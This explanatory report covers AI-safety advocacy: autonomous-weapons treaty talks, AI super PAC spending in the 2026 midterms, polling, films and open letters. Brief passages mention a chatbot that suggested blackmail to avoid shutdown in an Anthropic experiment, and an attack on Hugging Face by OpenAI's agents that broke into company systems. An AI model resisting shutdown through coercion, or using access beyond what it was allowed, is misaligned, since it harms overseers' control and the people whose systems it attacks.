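FLI has campaigned for more than a decade for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In 2015 it published an open letter from AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind. In 2017 it helped Stuart Russell of Berkeley make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small killer drones. FLI brought scientists and publicity to a campaign that the coalition Stop Killer Robots had started in 2013.

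Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Governments began these talks in 2014. The CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives each of its 128 parties a veto.

The campaign looked close to a breakthrough in autumn 2026. In September FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others, where ministers called for treaty negotiations. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft ready in 2027. In October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A few days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

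The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement halfway through the week. The talks ended shortly before 5am on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. States agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might have no legal force, according to the Guardian's report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A group of experts will continue drafting the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

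The Guardian mainly blames Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked a stronger mandate alone. But the difference between the accounts matters for what campaigners do next, because FLI has offices and lobbyists in Washington and very little prospect of influencing Moscow.

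The number of supporters is poor evidence of progress. A similar UN resolution won 166 votes in 2024, so rules already had wide support, and a few military powers were blocking them in Geneva. The remaining option is to negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, when willing governments wrote treaties outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where no country could veto them.

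### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its arm for Democrats is Jobs and Democracy, and its arm for Republicans is Defending Our Values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

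Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. The condition has limited force in practice, because if a company pays for a network's policy work, other donors' money can go to the super PACs.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together they spent more than a quarter of all the AI super PAC money in the congressional elections. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a nominee who shared its views.

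After that, the networks became cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million of its original funds of around $100 million.

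Spending on safe seats inflates a network's success rate. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks took as a model, boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks' influence is likewise better judged by their results in competitive races than by their total wins.

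| Race | Main AI spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from American Mission and a pro-data-centre group for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Florida 25th | $0.26 million from Think Big for Jared Moskowitz (D); $0.86 million from Defending Our Values for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana 1st | $0.59 million from American Mission for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
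| North Carolina 1st | $0.51 million from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $0.61 million against her from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th | $0.60 million from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | $0.96 million from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
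| Nebraska Senate | About $0.27 million from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

### Is the "pro-human movement" winning?

In *Statement*, Michael Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, said the election results showed that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who wanted to regulate AI and rejected those who took Silicon Valley's money. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

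A simpler explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Friedman (2026) noted the next morning, in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, that they had gained at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats. Democrats won every race listed above that had a Democratic nominee, regardless of which AI network had helped the Republican. Singer and Marques lost with money from the side that wants regulation, and Moskowitz won with money from the side that opposes it.

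Candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry also did badly. Voters may have disliked Republicans, which would have little to do with AI, or they may have resented technology billionaires and punished both industries. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The Florida race separates them better, because Leading the Future supported the Democrat there, but it is only one race and the sums were small.

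The advertising gives another reason for doubt. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Leading the Future's Democratic arm promoted a candidate in Utah as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", while another advert praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Such adverts told viewers about a candidate's attitude to Trump, so viewers' votes reveal little about what they think of AI.

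Kleinman's best evidence comes from ballot measures, where party labels and candidates' personalities matter less. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures, according to Stan. More than three-quarters of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI in a September CNN poll cited in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), and seven in ten opposed building data centres in their communities. In South Carolina, Andrews used the issue against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

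People who oppose a data centre do not necessarily support FLI's programme. They may object to the noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, and would object just as much if the data centre were not used for AI. A voter who would accept the data centre in another county has no obvious reason to want a ban on superintelligence.

The results support the narrower claim that AI money failed to frighten politicians as crypto money had in 2024, and that in some places it became an embarrassment. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Counting winners cannot show that voters chose candidates because of their views on AI, since one party won nearly everywhere that year. Showing this would require comparing those candidates with others from the same party in similar districts, or asking voters which issues had decided their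 vote.

### Inside institutions or outside them

Groups that work inside institutions help to draft bills, sit on expert panels and negotiate with companies. The case for this approach rests on SB 53, which applies to every large developer that serves California, including those that ignore FLI's questionnaires. It became law because its sponsors accepted a bill that Newsom would sign. It also specifies what an incident report should contain and which office should receive it, details that could not have come from public anger.

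The objection is that insiders tend to get only what their opponents will accept. Over two years in California and New York, the safety groups gave up nearly every provision that could have stopped a dangerous release. At the CCW, 12 years of discussion have not produced even an agreement to negotiate a binding text. Taking part can also do harm, since a government that is discussing a problem with experts can say that it is doing something about it.

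Outside pressure, through lawsuits, protests or ballot measures, works by giving its targets more to lose if they refuse. Character.AI could see that teenagers had become a legal risk whether or not it agreed with the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) about design. Similarly, the countries that wanted to ban landmines did not need permission from the countries that wanted to keep them.

Campaigners have little control over the results of lawsuits and treaties. A family may reasonably accept a private settlement just as its case is about to set a precedent, and a company may go bankrupt and sell its product to someone else. Major powers can also stay out of a treaty, and countries that joined can leave. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on landmines, and by early 2026 five European countries near Russia had left it because they wanted to have the weapons again.

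The two approaches depend on each other more than their supporters tend to admit. SB 1047 failed, but the publicity made it hard for Newsom not to sign a bill the following year, and its sponsors had a milder one ready. The judge in Garcia's case could let the design claims go ahead because earlier lawyers and legislators had built up product liability law. A group is weakest when it has outside support but no text to offer, or an excellent text but nobody outside who will make trouble if it fails. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have drafts and the support of a large majority of governments, but no way to impose consequences on Russia or the United States for refusing.

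## Public education and persuasion

Politicians have more reason to listen to campaigners when voters care about the subject, so many non-profits also try to change what the public knows or believes about AI. Education gives people knowledge or skills and can succeed even if they then reject the organisation's position, whereas persuasion succeeds only if they come to agree with it.

An advert or a lecture can be accurate or full of mistakes, so accuracy doesn't distinguish education from persuasion. Under US tax rules, which draw a similar distinction, a charity's advocacy can count as educational if it presents the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for people to form their own opinion.

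Many programmes combine public education with persuasion. The Future of Life Institute says in *Communications* that its outreach team aims to provide "accurate and accessible information". The same team has offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos and other media based on an essay by Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head. The prizes were for work that spread the essay's ideas and motivated people to act on them, so an entry that argued against the essay would presumably not have won.

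### A free weekend course

AI for People's online workshop on 8 and 9 August 2020 was closer to pure education than most advocacy work. Ziosi, who chaired the association, wrote that it wanted to narrow the gap in knowledge, action and "tools for change" between civil society and technical experts.

The two basic blocks required little or no programming. One used real data to show how software can sort texts by topic. In the other, Ziosi introduced the ethics of AI. The four advanced blocks covered building AI applications with PyTorch, a widely used programming toolkit; systems that generate images; systems that keep learning; and the ways different cultures understand AI. Guest speakers included the head of a foundation for open-source AI. All the lecturers were volunteers. The course was free, though AI for People suggested a €15 donation for the whole weekend.

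Such a course can teach people lasting skills. Someone who had written a small program in the PyTorch block could later audit an algorithm for a charity or build one for an advertising company, and the lesson would have succeeded either way. The ethics block was open to people who had never written code, such as lawyers or teachers.

The workshop could not reach many people because its virtual classroom had limited space, and places went to whoever registered first. People who give up a summer weekend to learn about AI are probably already interested in it. There seems to be no record of how many came or what they did afterwards, so the workshop's effect is unknown.

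### Films, talks and a podcast

In 2018 the director Jeff Orlowski began working with the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) and its co-founder Tristan Harris on *The Social Dilemma*, a film that mixes interviews with acted scenes to show how social media companies hold people's attention. Netflix released it in September 2020. By 2025 it had reached more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries, according to CHT's *Awareness in Action* (2025).

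Facebook complained that the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* "buries the substance in sensationalism". Two Australian media scholars, Barnet and Bossio (2020), were less critical in *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*. They judged the film fairly accurate about how platforms harvest personal data to target adverts, but thought it fell short on what to do about the problem.

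CHT says that the 42 state attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 directly cited the film as a catalyst, and that the film helped to spur a large group of lawsuits by families and school districts. A citation by a prosecutor would be much better evidence of influence than a viewing figure. But the attorneys general also had thousands of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked in 2021, and they may have cited a popular film because it was a convenient way to explain a case they already meant to bring. CHT's list of achievements should also be read with some care, because it still has an editor's placeholder where the name of a second parents' group should be.

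Research on a documentary about eating less meat gives another reason for caution about what films achieve. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* reports three randomised experiments. In one, 68% of people who had just watched the film intended to eat less meat, compared with 20% of those who had not watched it. In another, which gave participants less reason to say what the researchers wanted to hear, the film made no difference to how much meat people reported eating 12 days later. Changing a vote or writing to a senator may be easier than changing one's diet, but people probably fall short of their intentions there too.

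CHT turned to AI with a talk called "The AI Dilemma", which Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin gave to a private gathering of technologists in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that AI companies were racing to release products without adequate safety measures. CHT also showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York and Washington. The recording has had 3.6 million views, and CHT says the talk informed briefings to state governors and brought the idea of an "AI race" into mainstream conversation. Many other people were describing AI as a race that spring, so it is hard to attribute the idea's spread to one talk.

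The video's description, which Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* reproduces, encouraged viewers to consider asking their political representatives for hearings and "adequate guardrails". This turned the lecture into a campaign, but the request was probably not lobbying under US tax law because it did not mention specific legislation.

Harris, Raskin and their co-founder Randima Fernando also appear in *The AI Doc*, a film by Daniel Roher that opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Roher interviewed heads of AI companies as well as their critics, so the film gives viewers some grounds for disagreeing with CHT. CHT's follow-up material for viewers is more directed. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide, then a "roadmap" of seven principles with matching laws, and finally an invitation to join a "Human Movement". When the film reached Netflix and other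 services that September, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) said that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, a figure that refers to the services' subscribers rather than the people who watched the film.

A guest on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, can talk for 45 minutes and explain doubts and exceptions that a 60-second advert has to leave out. According to its listing, the podcast has appeared roughly every fortnight since 2019, and its 160 episodes total about 120 hours. It also promotes the organisation's own programme, as in an April 2026 episode on the roadmap.

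### Paid creators and television adverts

For about a decade, donors to AI safety groups mostly funded work aimed at universities, think tanks and government rather than the general public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. They now also fund people who already have an audience. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its Digital Media Accelerator, which planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, took experienced creators, including one who had made videos about romance novels, and required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

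A paid collaboration with an established creator can draw far more views than a safety group's own channel. ControlAI, a British group, had just over 8,000 views in total by spring 2026 on the videos its YouTube channel carried in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

Creators who accept sponsorship do not always share the sponsor's view. ControlAI sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a YouTube science channel run by Hank Green, and the episode drew 1.8 million views. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed critics of AI hype as well as an author whose book predicts human extinction. Viewers who watch more than the sponsored episode can hear several opinions. Sponsored videos by creators who share the sponsor's view are closer to advertising, even when they explain the science well.

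FLI's "Protect What's Human" campaign is clearly persuasion. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced on 9 February that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That is more than FLI spent on all media and outreach in 2025. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, for adverts on television, streaming services and websites, according to the local news site Cardinal & Pine.

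The two adverts, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show carpenters cutting wood, farmers touching wheat and parents talking to their children. One says that "our hands built America" and that machines never replaced the people who used them. According to Combs in *'Protect what's human'*, the other asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. The closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI". The quoted lines contain no statistics and do not mention human extinction. Viewers learn almost nothing about how AI works or which law FLI wants.

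### Polls as arguments

Campaigners also use opinion polls to persuade politicians that a policy is popular. FLI surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, ten days after the adverts began. Respondents saw pairs of opposing statements and said which they preferred. FLI published the results alongside the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles it had helped to organise.

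In the main pair of statements in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), Statement A described AI that serves people without replacing them, with humans in charge, children protected, strong privacy rights and companies accountable for harm. Statement B described fast progress with few heavy rules, where safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred A to B by 80% to 10%, which *New Poll* calls "a clear public mandate".

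Few people seem likely to choose B. Statement A combines half a dozen popular aims, and someone who cares about only one of them, such as protecting children, has to accept the rest. Neither statement mentions a drawback, so respondents did not have to say whether they would still want strong oversight if it delayed a medical treatment or helped a Chinese company take the lead. The wording matters much more than FLI's margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, which is too small to matter beside a 70-point gap.

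A later poll by the AI Policy Institute, another body that argues for regulation, shows how much the alternative offered can change people's answers. When *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban it. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it.

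In FLI's poll on its best-known proposal, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, and 9% disagreed. Respondents were not offered an alternative policy. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. That ban is broader than FLI's, which would allow a good deal of further progress. In the same poll, 82% wanted companies to prove that they could control an AI smarter than people before building one. Most voters apparently want proof of safety first, but many of those who agree with a prohibition might choose strict standards if offered them.

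| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Human control and accountability, or speed and few rules? | 80% to 10% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards, or no regulation? | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% to 21% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much, 26% about right |
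| Melbourne Business School, advanced economies | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 38% yes, 37% no, 25% balanced |

University researchers who are not campaigning on the issue also find that most Americans want more regulation, though by smaller margins. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adult citizens in the same weeks as FLI's survey. Besides the figures in the table, its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 42% a negative one. Among Republicans, 53% said the government had done too little, while FLI found that 73% of Trump voters preferred Statement A. The two groups are not identical, but the difference suggests that FLI's wording made the parties' views look closer than they are.

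People are more divided on questions about AI in general. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found that people in advanced economies were split almost evenly over whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, while half of those in emerging economies thought the benefits were greater. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes American views as mixed. But Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covered 25 countries, found that more people were concerned than excited about AI's growing use.

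Companies also commission polls. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in autumn 2025. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and usually decides which answers go in the headline. Readers can check for this by reading the full wording of the questions and considering which answers were available to someone with mixed feelings.

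### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made this point, and one cited a book by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as a story that is easy to discuss but may not concern the greatest risk. *Nature* objected more sharply in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK House of Lords worried that such fears would distract policymakers.

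*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from present harms. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

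Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how serious they would be. The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about present harms. The rating of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could easily have been chance.

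In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. Based on the published figures, the 95% range for that estimate runs from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

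In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cited the study as confirmation that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. Gilardi drew a more modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments address only part of the objection. A participant can give every risk a high rating, but a parliamentary committee has limited days and a newspaper has limited pages. Five headlines are also very different from years of coverage. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, at a time when civil rights need more of their attention. A survey of the public would not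 detect this effect. Testing her claim would require comparing hearings, bills and staff time before and after safety groups became prominent.

### Which messages move people

Appeals to fear of extinction may be a poor way to win support, even if they do not crowd out other worries about AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, has said that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships.

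The foundation's main experiment supports a slightly different claim. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking from four randomly chosen messages the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

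This method makes people choose between messages, so it is good at ranking them, but it cannot show whether the lowest-ranked message would persuade someone who saw it alone. A low rank is also compatible with widespread worry, and people seem to worry about catastrophe without expecting to do anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls, including the foundation's own, in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. About as many were concerned about relationships (60%) or jobs (57%) in the foundation's 2025 survey of five countries.

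Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. For example, a single message about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The research measured what people said would move them, but in the focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue with political action.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have made the 2025 results out of date. In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risk were fairly persuasive to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack, which most participants had not heard of. *Topline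 AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect".

The comparison is weaker evidence than the headline experiments, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and because focus groups are too small to represent the country. Still, the finding fits the explanation Trippenbach and colleagues had given for their own results, that people struggle to engage with dangers they have no example of. In the first round, participants also supported six specific policies, including incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

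FLI's adverts follow the advice to talk about work and children. This raises a question of candour, because a safety group whose main purpose is to prevent extreme risks is asking for support on other grounds. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they hope everyday worries will create demand for rules that reduce AI risks more generally. The strategy is fair if the group also wants the protections it advertises, and there is some evidence that FLI does. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida to train crisis counsellors and let residents report harm from companion chatbots, measures that would do little to stop a superintelligence from escaping control.

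### Fear and hype

Opponents of regulation accuse the safety groups of frightening people. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book whose co-author Green interviewed, but this does not show what caused the attack. Sacks and Lehane both work for interests that would gain if the warnings stopped.

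The way some videos find an audience is better evidence for the charge. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and it then drew 10 million views. He based the change on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, so the new title had some support. But a creator who judges titles by views will tend to choose the most alarming one the facts support, and a funder who counts views will reward that choice.

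Some campaigns also rely partly on fear. Harris told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that companies and countries will stop racing once they fear a shared loss more than they fear losing to a rival. Nuclear arms control offers some support for this. If the danger is real, a calm message that left people unworried would mislead them too. Aguirre makes this argument, conceding that his warnings sound "alarmist" but insisting that only a year or two remain to get AI under control. His defence depends entirely on whether that forecast is right. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in spring 2026 that most experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The Hugging Face attack that July made loss of control less hypothetical, but agents that break into a company's computers are still far from threatening everyone alive.

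Some researchers who study present harms accuse safety advocates of hype. They argue that talk of all-powerful AI flatters the companies by making their products sound more capable than they are. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, replies that advocates are not raising the alarm to help the laboratories, though he thinks many are too friendly with them and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. The industry's behaviour mostly supports him, since companies that profited from the alarm would have little reason to finance super PACs against the people raising it. Anthropic is a partial exception, because its reputation for caution helps it more when the public is worried, and its rivals accuse safety groups of promoting rules that would favour it.

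## Coalitions and joint statements

Adverts and films can win people over, but an organisation must also show politicians and companies who agrees with it. The easiest way is a joint statement, which many people or organisations sign without committing to further joint work. Members of a coalition also share a plan, staff or money for a common aim. A membership body is a permanent organisation with its own rules, and its members usually pay fees or vote, whether or not they campaign together. The Partnership on AI is a membership body, and Access Now had to resign to leave it, whereas someone who regrets signing an open letter can ask the organisers to remove their name.

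A joint statement is quick to produce and lets people express views they might hesitate to express alone. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to CAIS's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and CAIS hoped a short text would make it easier. The sentence is too short to propose specific policies, so a legislator who agreed with it would still not know what to vote for.

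A coalition suits work that is too large for one group, such as following AI bills in dozens of states. A membership body is better for long-term relationships, including those between opponents, who can keep meeting after they disagree.

### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the preceding weeks, and more than 50,000 people signed within two months.

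Press coverage of the open letter calling for an AI pause focused on a few famous signatories, such as Elon Musk. To find out what the others thought, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

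The letter's signatories wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which matters in an industry where no company wants to slow down alone. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Many signatories worried less about extinction than about misinformation, fraud or lost jobs.

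These interviews are weak evidence about the letter's 50,000 signatories. Three-quarters of those contacted did not take part, and the sample came from the earliest signatories, many of whom FLI had invited personally. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, when it was already obvious that no pause was coming, so some people may have remembered themselves as less hopeful than they had been. Even so, the replies are enough to show that FLI could not truthfully count all 50,000 signatures as support for what the letter asked for.

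None of the leading laboratories paused. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that the company was not yet training GPT-5. Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, in the same month he signed. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, had said a pause was unlikely because each company would have to trust the others to stop as well.

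Three years later the companies began making similar requests themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in advanced AI. In the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed to go public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged a slowdown again that September (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is a more obvious reason for the change of tone than the 2023 letter.

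### The call to prohibit superintelligence

FLI's October 2025 statement was much shorter than the pause letter and asked for more. Instead of a six-month pause, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

The conditions also made the text easier to sign. A computer scientist who expects a consensus on safety within five years and a bishop who hopes there will never be one can both support it. Neither has to say who would measure the consensus or how much public support is enough.

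The signatories differed from those of the pause letter, which had drawn its authority from researchers. Two of the most eminent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the new statement, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also listed the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry among the first names. Hundreds of others had signed at the launch, and the total passed 100,000 after FLI opened the statement to the public.

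No leading AI company adopted the ban, and Meta had named a division after superintelligence that summer. The proposal gained more support in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The announcement came eleven months after the open letter, which is fairly fast, but many bills announced in Congress never reach a vote.

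### A declaration from New Orleans

FLI then tried to get a broad group to agree on much more than one sentence. In January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott in New Orleans. They did not know who else was coming until they entered the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reproduces a report by The Verge. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, Trump supporters and people who had wanted Sanders to run for president. The secrecy probably helped, because nobody could refuse to come on account of another guest.

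The meeting probably ran from 26 to 28 January, the dates in the heading of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), although The Verge places it in early January. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, FLI's head, Anthony Aguirre, opened the meeting by saying that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulation.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that smaller groups had drafted the text at several workshops and that the New Orleans meeting was held to ratify it. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Keep The Future Human* acknowledges that FLI wrote the preamble, which describes a "race to replace" people in their jobs, their decisions and even their friendships. FLI had also organised the drafting and chosen the guests. The backers' agreement was real, but its breadth partly reflects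 whom FLI invited.

FLI published the declaration on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings:

- keeping humans in charge
- avoiding concentration of power
- protecting the human experience
- human agency and liberty
- responsibility and accountability for AI companies

Some of the principles are quite specific, such as denying AI systems legal personhood, requiring companies to label bots as bots, and holding executives criminally liable for certain extreme harms.

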